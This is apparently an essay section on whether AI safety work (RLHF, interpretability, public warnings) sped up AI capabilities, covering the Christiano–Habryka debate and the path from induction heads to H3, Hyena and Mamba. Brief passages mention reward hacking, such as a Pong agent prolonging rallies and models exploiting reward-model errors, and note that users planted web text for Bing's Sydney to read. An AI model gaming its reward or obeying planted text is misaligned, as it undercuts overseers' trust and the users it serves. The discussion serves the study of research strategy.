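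The demonstration would have been difficult to keep secret. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling language models, three months before the scaling-law paper came out. In June 2020, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 as a commercial service. From then on, a competitor could learn the most important fact, that the model worked, by typing in some questions, even without an explanation of how it worked.

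OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping GPT-3 internal or not building it, but it would have given up revenue and attention it needed to pay for larger models. Its charter also required it to stay at the cutting edge. Although OpenAI expected to publish less, it released the scaling laws with all their constants less than a year after withholding GPT-2 to prevent spam and fake news.

MIRI's rule might not have stopped the paper either, because its authors could have argued that publishing had a specific safety benefit, since a forecast can't persuade people of a danger if nobody sees it. The strongest argument for releasing the finding was also the reason it was dangerous, because evidence that powerful AI is coming soon attracts investors as well as safety researchers.

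Anthropic later adopted a stricter policy. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the company generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and initially kept it for safety research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release by about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. The race started anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint may have postponed the race by those few months, but one company could not prevent it once another had a product ready.

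### Warnings that drew people into AI

People who warned about AGI have also been accused of hastening it by making it sound important. In a post of 3 February 2023, quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the subject seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

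Altman was a founder of OpenAI and knew why he had started it, though he also had a reason to needle a prominent critic, and the newsletter read his post as a retort. The claim about DeepMind also has some support, because Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. The phrase "more than anyone else" is much harder to believe, since the inventors of the Transformer and the OpenAI employees who trained GPT-3 have a better claim.

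It is also uncertain how much later these companies would have started without the warnings. By the early 2010s, deep learning's results were impressive enough to attract people on their own. Clark, for instance, was a journalist who became convinced by plotting image-recognition scores and reading research papers. Concern about safety brought in the first founders, but it also led people to start competitors to existing laboratories. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google's ownership, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its approach to safety. Some people in the alignment community think this was good on balance, since otherwise the industry might have been run entirely by people who had never thought about the danger.

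Withholding research results would not have prevented any of this, because the founders and investors were acting on the claim that AGI was possible and would matter enormously, and didn't need MIRI's results to do so. Yudkowsky could have avoided the effect only by keeping quiet about the danger, and he would then have lost the researchers and donors whom the same warnings brought to alignment. MIRI has accepted this risk more openly since it turned to public communications in 2023. By then the leading companies already had the world's attention and billions of dollars, so investors were less likely to learn anything new from another warning.

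## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment method, arguably did more than any of MIRI's theories to make AI more powerful sooner. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about misaligned AI developed it and published it in stages from 2017. Dario Amodei has said he scaled up language models to make RLHF work. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and rival companies rushed to catch up.

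### How the method works

A model trained only to predict text tends to continue a prompt, whether or not that helps the user. In one example from RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the prompt is the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A large model gave the right name but then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training answered that George W. Bush was president and gave his dates in office.

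Engineers can get part of the way by asking people to write good answers and training the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. But people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and nobody has a formula for helpfulness. RLHF makes use of people's ability to compare. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

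1. People write good answers to a sample of prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many prompts, and people rank them. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The language model answers more prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm gradually makes high-scoring answers more likely.

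The reward model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a single number, r(x, y). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the answer that the person preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

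The reward model learns from comparisons, so nobody has to rate a summary on an absolute scale. If the model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. In both cases, training raises the chosen summary's score relative to the other's, but the push is 2.7 times as strong after the less likely choice, B (0.73 compared with 0.27).

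The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a language model that optimizes hard for its score may find answers that score well and are bad. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1. If training has made summary A 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, and A's total is 0.9. Suppose the reward model also mistakenly gives a nonsensical phrase a score of 2.0. If training has made the phrase three million times as likely, the penalty is about 1.5 and the total is only 0.5. The sensible summary therefore has the higher total, despite its lower raw score.

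### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the first large demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program receives the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Most strikingly, the researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to define in a formula.

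They presented the work as a step towards AI systems whose objectives match human values. They also found an early example of the problem that the drift penalty addresses. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

Other researchers had been publishing work on learning from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same approach as one from 2012. They scaled the method up by making it cheap enough to use with deep learning. Training an Atari player cost roughly $25 in computing and $36 in human labour.

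Paul Christiano wanted to apply the method to language next. A mid-2017 attempt used an LSTM, an older type of network, and did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI finished a version with Transformers in 2019. Its summaries mostly copied sentences from the original text. The hired raters liked this more than the researchers did.

Stiennon and colleagues fixed this largely by supervising the raters more closely. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the feedback models' preference rates by about five percentage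 points. The researchers said they were motivated partly by a long-term concern about misaligned AI, since mistakes that are easy to spot in a summary may become subtle and dangerous in more powerful systems.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train GPT-3 on nearly everything OpenAI's customers asked it to do. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred answers from the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

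The extra training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Even a company that cared only about profit therefore had a reason to invest in this work.

### Usefulness and ability

People preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one with 135 times as many parameters, but the comparison measured how well the models followed instructions. The small model did not acquire the large one's knowledge, so the difference in size overstates the compute-equivalent gain. RLHF on its own lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses, but did not eliminate them, by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text.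 GPT-3 could also do many of the same tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully. In one example, it answered a question about a piece of code roughly half the time.

RLHF therefore did much more to make existing abilities accessible than to create new ones. If capabilities are what a system can do, whether or not its makers intend it, the direct gain was modest. But RLHF also advanced capabilities indirectly, because customers pay for abilities they can use, and that revenue funds the next training run.

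*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) used this kind of work as an example of a capabilities externality. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences over tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making a model more generally intelligent. The paper recommended that safety researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and aim to improve the balance between them. It suggested training on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, rather than on preferences about tasks.

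InstructGPT fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's description fairly well. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted during training, OpenAI put helpfulness first. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions, and it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to do so. The training also had safety benefits. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a model that invents fewer facts is also a better product, so even this benefit is hard to separate from commercial progress in the way Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted.

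### The ten-billion-dollar argument

ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT and another OpenAI project, WebGPT, which trained a model to browse the internet. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 after working on safety at DeepMind, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". He also writes that the OpenAI researcher John Schulman had presented WebGPT as alignment work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest.

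Two months after the launch, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work on the method. He recalled that before 2017 most researchers thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if somebody did. He wanted to get past that objection to harder problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work people can't easily evaluate. He thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI because it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now".

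Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, then found that he and Habryka were using different totals. Habryka put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by large companies. Ten billion is 2–5% of that, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

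Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money it attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and would therefore hasten AGI three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than that. He believed RLHF deserved half the credit, which would mean it brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed, in a footnote he added later, that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

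These numbers are guesses, and neither man claimed otherwise. Habryka checked his $10 billion figure by assuming that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that new products account for half of the variation. New products would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. This shows only that the figure is possible. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major technology companies would invest a total of about $50 billion. The same $10 billion would be a larger share of a smaller total and would presumably matter more.

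Christiano also objected that people could tell a similar story about many other events, such as the invention of the Transformer or Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI, and that the effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained. He later withdrew part of this objection. The combined variation from independent causes of equal size grows with the square root of their number. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 10 × √100 = 100.

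Later spending has far exceeded $10 billion. Ngo quotes a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. This doesn't show that Habryka was right, because nobody knows how much of the boom would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano believed that the public was underestimating language models and would have realised it soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so on his view ChatGPT brought the boom forward by a few months at most. That is a better defence of ChatGPT's launch than of RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4.

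Even Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks is less than the six months that the first section's illustrative calculation assumed when somebody uses a published insight, but it is large enough to matter. He was more worried about the race now including Google and Microsoft as a whole than about the number of weeks. He expected them to be less careful than the laboratories already in the lead, and he thought regulation would become harder.

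### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had nearly the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anybody could use, whereas earlier models had mainly been tools for developers.

The participants had one pair of models to compare: OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with it and released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter had found 002 unimpressive when trying to hold realistic conversations with it, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better the day it came out. Another found ChatGPT roughly as good as 003, with a worse interface.

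This comparison can't settle the dispute. OpenAI might have changed the training data or other methods between the two models. One commenter, citing OpenAI's documentation, also explained that 002 seems to have learned by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. If so, human feedback had already improved 002, and the gap between the models reflects only what the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm added. That contribution could be small even if human feedback as a whole was essential.

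The InstructGPT experiments provide a cleaner test. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate contractors' example answers. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, at least for that set of customers and prompts. Ngo reports that the AI researcher Beth Barnes thinks results like these probably overstate the benefit because the model learned to please the same raters who judged it. That may explain part of the preference, but contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

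Ngo overstates the result. He says the large model that lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had already received supervised fine-tuning, but according to Ouyang and colleagues it was the original GPT-3. Most of InstructGPT's advantage could therefore have come from learning to follow instructions at all.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka saw Sydney as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. But the belief that Sydney lacked RLHF came from a guess by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. It often repeated itself, for example, which even text-davinci-002 did not do. Sydney also read web pages, and some users had planted text for it to find.

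A commenter in this exchange suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. Tests that average over ordinary questions would show little of that benefit, but it would matter to a large company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot. This would explain why Christiano saw a modest difference while Habryka saw a decisive one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has since agreed with Habryka on this. DeepMind used RLHF for its own chatbot, Sparrow. In remarks that Ngo quotes, Hassabis said that people had not found the raw networks very compelling to talk to, and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His view deserves considerable weight because he runs a company that competes on capabilities and has no obvious reason to flatter alignment researchers.

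### Whether others would have done it anyway

The remaining defence of RLHF is that somebody else would soon have developed it. Christiano argued that this became more certain as the method became more valuable. He thought Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if alignment researchers had asked him to. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

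There is good evidence that other researchers could have developed the components of RLHF. By 2019 a separate group had trained a summariser on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and the drift penalty came from earlier work on dialogue. Other researchers had found another way to make models follow instructions, by training them on large collections of standard language tasks with the instructions written out. Two such models, FLAN and T0, came out in 2021. Ouyang and colleagues retrained GPT-3 on the same collections, and people preferred InstructGPT to both retrained models nearly 80% of the time. The alternatives were worse, but without RLHF, companies would have had a strong incentive to improve them.

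But the same small group of people contributed to almost every early RLHF project at a leading laboratory. Habryka challenged Christiano to name a team that had not come out of Christiano's own circle. Anthropic and DeepMind, the obvious candidates, don't qualify. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, led the development of Sparrow after he moved to DeepMind. Hassabis said he had expected RLHF to fail there because "just using RL seemed too easy". On his own, he might not have tried it for some time. Habryka also pointed out that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a rival doing the same thing. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

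In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture made a general objection to Christiano's reasoning. Markets become efficient only under heavy competition, so an idea can be valuable without anybody being about to find it. In 2020 very few organisations could train a model like GPT-3, and fewer still were trying to turn one into an assistant. RLHF or a substitute was almost certainly coming anyway, but alignment researchers probably made it arrive sooner and work better.

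A commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work did nothing for alignment, and if they wouldn't have, it helped capabilities. Christiano replied that timing matters in both cases and that the benefits and harms have to be weighed against each other. His logic is right, but it means that if the inevitability of RLHF reduces the harm of developing it early, it also reduces the benefit he claims.

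### Nielsen's dilemma

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, made a broader criticism later in 2023. He admired the honesty of Christiano's post but thought Christiano had only partly faced how much his work would hasten dangerous AI. Nielsen argued that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, and easier for other companies to build on. He compared it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He also thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post abuse in 2016, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only on their inside pages.

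Christiano had already replied to this sort of argument. He likened making AI less obedient in order to delay it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He also relied on the overhang argument that people at OpenAI had used to defend scaling, and thought more abrupt progress later would cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

Ngo finds this reply too convenient. People at AI companies used it to defend speeding up investment, algorithms and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. If safety researchers accelerate every input they can, eventually nothing will be left to hold it back. He also notes that Christiano expected AI to speed up its own development gradually, which would make early progress compound. These are strong objections to using the reply as a general excuse, but they don't show that a particular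 delay would have helped. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

Nielsen described a dilemma in which humanity may need practical alignment work to build safe systems, but that work also brings unsafe ones closer. He did not conclude that people should stop doing it. His argument applies to any method that makes AI dependable. A laboratory that followed it consistently would have to withhold alignment methods in proportion to how well they worked, and would eventually have to withhold a complete solution.

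RLHF may have sped up AI more by giving safety researchers a reason to scale up language models than by its effect on ChatGPT. Irving recalled that his team struggled to make language models follow instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their role in training large language models, not RLHF itself. He told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

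### Could OpenAI have kept it secret?

Nobody could have kept the basic idea of RLHF secret in 2017, because it had been in academic papers for years. The improvements that made it practical were better candidates for secrecy. OpenAI could have withheld the 2020 and 2022 papers and left competitors to work out how to train the raters, set the penalty and protect the model's other skills.

Secrecy would have slowed some competitors but probably not the most important ones. DeepMind employees co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Irving later took his experience to DeepMind. Anthropic's founders knew the method before they left OpenAI. OpenAI also hired many outside contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors didn't need to know the loss function, but they almost certainly knew that OpenAI was paying people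 to rank a model's answers.

The research did not require a product. Stiennon and colleagues used old Reddit posts, and contractors wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT because GPT-3's customers rarely submitted suitable ones. But OpenAI then relied on customers for most of the prompts, and it wanted to learn how the method performed in real use. As with GPT-3, selling the result revealed the most valuable information, in this case that a well-behaved chatbot was possible and that a huge number of people wanted one. Google's managers could see this without reading about reward models. In early 2023 analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

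The decision to release ChatGPT therefore mattered more than the decision to publish the papers. OpenAI could have kept the chatbot private for a while, as Anthropic did with Claude. A secrecy policy like MIRI's, which covers research results, would have had little effect on the investment that Habryka and Christiano were arguing about unless it also covered products.

RLHF supports Soares's warning that nobody can foresee what an idea will lead to in five or ten years. In 2017 researchers used it to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Five and a half years later it was part of ChatGPT, which analysts called the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Even Christiano seems to have misjudged it. Habryka remembered him arguing that RLHF was unlikely to have a large commercial effect, because otherwise people working on capabilities would already have been developing it. A reviewer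 deciding case by case would probably have allowed the 2017 paper to be published. Only secrecy by default might have prevented that, and it would also have kept a great deal of harmless work unpublished.

Keeping RLHF secret would also have hurt alignment research. Christiano hoped that RLHF would lead to better methods, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and he thought researchers needed a working basic version first. Ngo thinks those better methods have mostly failed to appear and that companies have instead handed more of the judging to AI systems. If he is right, early publication helped alignment less than Christiano expected, and the case for delaying it is stronger. But Ouyang and colleagues also wanted a method cheap enough that companies would have no excuse to leave their models unaligned, and OpenAI could not have achieved that by keeping the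 method to itself.

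## Interpretability findings and new model architectures

Interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, has contributed to the design of a new model architecture, even though it looks safer to publish than RLHF. RLHF's inventors always meant people to train models with it, whereas explaining an existing model does not produce a better one. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a small mechanism inside language models, and nine months later a group led from Stanford had used their description to help design a competitor to the Transformer. Later designs from the same family now form part of some large language models. The researchers at each step recorded much of what they had borrowed, so readers can judge how much the safety research contributed.

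### Induction heads

A language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced much of this ability to a simple copying rule. If "A B" appeared earlier in the prompt and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B".

The rule depends on attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that compare tokens and move information between them. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some pages later, "Harry" again. Two heads in different layers then work together:

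1. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it. The network's internal data for "Potter" now also records that "Harry" came just before.
2. At the second "Harry", the other head looks for an earlier token that came just after "Harry". It finds "Potter" and makes that word a more likely prediction.

The second of these is the induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model has not merely memorised common phrases. A one-layer model can't do this, because a single head compares two tokens without information about what came before either of them.

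Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers. Those with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed and in-context learning jumped. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Before the change, the probability that a model gave to the correct token was less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, taking a geometric average. Afterwards, it was about 1.5 times as high (e^0.4).

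"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) reports that nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models seemed to come from induction heads, because it largely disappeared when those heads were switched off. For larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the paper offers correlations and some suggestive examples, such as an induction head that also helped translate between English, French and German, and it calls this case circumstantial.

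One of their experiments was itself a change to the architecture. In a Transformer, each token has a key, a list of numbers that later tokens use to decide whether it is relevant. Olsson and colleagues mixed each key with the one before it:

new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1),

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. A single head could now see what came before a token, and one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had previously lacked. The researchers did this to test their explanation, but they had also found a cheap way to make a very small model more capable.

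The researchers had good safety reasons for the work. They hoped that reverse-engineering networks would eventually let people check whether a model was safe. They also wanted to know whether in-context learning came from a hidden optimizer, a possibility Hubinger and his co-authors had raised in 2019. They saw no sign of one, and in small models the main mechanism was only copying.

### Recall tests and the H3 layer

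Where a Transformer looks back at every earlier token, a state-space model keeps only a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input, x_i is the state and y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The equations come from control engineering. By 2022, models based on them worked well for audio and other continuous signals but less well for language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) investigated why.

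They used two small tests of recall, citing the Anthropic researchers' argument that variants of these tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction test, a model has to repeat whatever followed a special symbol earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2". The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space designs.

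| Design | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed H3 to supply both. It makes three transformed copies of its input, Q, K and V, and computes

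Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries and each SSM is a small state-space model. In the example above, SSM_shift delays K by one step, so that when "2" arrives the layer still has "a" to hand. Multiplying by V then lets "2" into memory because "a" came before it. SSM_diag holds "2" for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying by Q releases it when "a" appears again. Other copies of the circuit handle the other letters.

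The delay does the same job as the first head in Anthropic's two-head circuit and closely resembles the mixed keys in Anthropic's experiment. Fu and colleagues wrote that research into the mechanisms of language models and similar explorations "have informed the design of H3". But they also built on linear attention, a cheaper approximation of attention, and on two earlier state-space methods, HiPPO and S4. They credited the associative recall test to a 2016 paper, published six years before Anthropic's.

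H3 also did better than the two older designs on ordinary text. Perplexity is e raised to a language model's average error, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the older designs and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid that used attention in two of its twelve layers and H3 in the rest beat the Transformer with 19.6.

However, a hybrid of attention and Gated State Spaces scored 19.8, almost as well, although Gated State Spaces alone had barely beaten random guessing on the induction test. Two attention layers can probably supply most of the recall that the other layers lack. If this is also true of larger models, the feature of H3 most influenced by interpretability matters least in hybrids, the kind of model developers later built at scale.

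### Speed on long texts

State-space models are attractive because attention requires so much computation on long texts. For a text of n tokens, attention's computation grows as n², while H3's grows as n log n. The ratio between them is n / log₂ n, which at 100,000 tokens is 100,000 / 16.6, or roughly 6,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors.

The saving for a whole layer is much smaller. Fu and colleagues showed that H3 takes time proportional to d²n + dn log n, where d is the width of the network. The first term comes from ordinary matrix multiplications, which a Transformer also needs. At 100,000 tokens and a width of 2,048, the width of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first term is about 4.2 × 10^11 and the second only 3.4 × 10^9. Attention's n²d term is about 2 × 10^13. An H3 layer therefore needs about 50 times less computation than an attention layer, again ignoring constants.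 A hybrid saves less because it keeps a few attention layers.

Computer chips also run attention very efficiently, so Fu and colleagues had to write special software before their models could compete. Their 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid then generated 1,240 tokens a second after a 1,536-token prompt, compared with 520 for a similar Transformer.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the approach further. Hyena is a more general version of H3 that can alternate multiplication and long-range filtering any number of times. The researchers chose their tests from "recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder, with more symbols and much longer sequences. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

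Hyena was 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention at about 64,000 tokens, where n / log₂ n is about 4,000. It was twice as fast at 8,000 tokens and slower on much shorter texts. It also matched a Transformer of 355 million parameters with about 20% less training computation, though the next size down saved almost nothing.

These tests sped up the research. Fu and colleagues trained their test models on 5,000 short examples, which takes almost no compute compared with training a real language model. Poli and colleagues found that their tests ranked designs in the same order as a large collection of real text did. Such a test lets a designer discard bad ideas in an afternoon. The Anthropic researchers gave designers a reason to believe that a test as simple as the recall test mattered for language, although they had not invented it.

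### The 2023 debate about publishing

In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had until then seemed mostly theoretical. The post also quoted an acknowledgement from Hyena's designers that their work "would not have been possible" without several things, including research on the mechanisms of Transformers. An April 2023 draft of the Hyena paper does not include that sentence in its acknowledgements, so the quotation presumably comes from another version. The draft does credit interpretability for the tests.

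The post's author thought that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that architectures of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art. But the example made the author take the risks of publishing more seriously. One suggestion was to learn from military research, in which scientists share results privately with selected colleagues. The author also believed that alignment was unlikely to succeed without extremely good interpretability, and that secrecy would greatly slow interpretability research. The author ended up unsure whether publishing was worth the risk.

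One commenter replied that other researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that none of these had contributed to the best models or "persisted with scaling". The commenter cited the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computation tend to beat hand-designed structure. The commenter admitted that this record was weak evidence of safety. If few advances last, past failures are of little use in predicting whether the next advance will fail, and a single success could have a very large effect.

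Another commenter thought interpretability was harmful on balance, arguing that alignment is harder than capabilities research and fewer people work on it, so a finding that helps both will mostly help capabilities. This commenter wanted researchers to concentrate on subjects such as how a model represents its values, which would be less useful to people designing faster networks. Someone else pointed out that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem like alignment could be extremely valuable.

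A third commenter argued that interpretability was still far from dangerous and that significant barriers to publishing would be "toxic" to a young field. The commenter thought the benefit of building a thriving academic discipline outweighed some help to capabilities, and would welcome capabilities researchers switching to interpretability. The commenter also told junior researchers to worry less, because their first project was very unlikely to have any effect, good or bad.

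The thread contained some evidence that interpretability had helped alignment too. Two groups had found ways to change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. According to one participant, interpretability research on a network trained to play the board game Othello had inspired one of these methods. The methods were at an early stage and did not solve alignment, but H3 was also unfinished as an advance in capabilities.

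### From H3 to Mamba and hybrid models

The author's doubts about the architecture seemed sound for H3 and Hyena. But in December 2023, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, who both had long experience with state-space models, produced a stronger successor. Dao had been one of H3's two lead authors, and Gu had helped develop HiPPO and S4.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, started from two tests. One was the induction test, for which they cited the Anthropic researchers. The other was selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore filler scattered between them at random intervals. A model that updates its state in the same way at every step finds this difficult, because it can keep track of time but can't respond to content. Gu and Dao therefore made some of the update rules depend on the current token. In the simplest case this gives

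h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t,

where h_t is the state, x_t is the input and g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from x_t. If the token is a filler such as "um", g_t can be close to 0 and the state hardly changes. If the old context no longer matters, g_t can be close to 1 and the new token replaces it.

Gu and Dao found that H3's design was only a partial solution. An H3 block scored 57.0% on selective copying with the older S4 layer inside it and 99.7% with Mamba's new layer. On the induction test, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and gave perfect answers on sequences of a million, while no other design worked on sequences more than twice its training length.

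A version of Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of standard language tests, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a Transformer with 6.9 billion. Mamba could generate text about five times as fast as a Transformer of the same size, and the computation it needed grew only in proportion to the length of the text.

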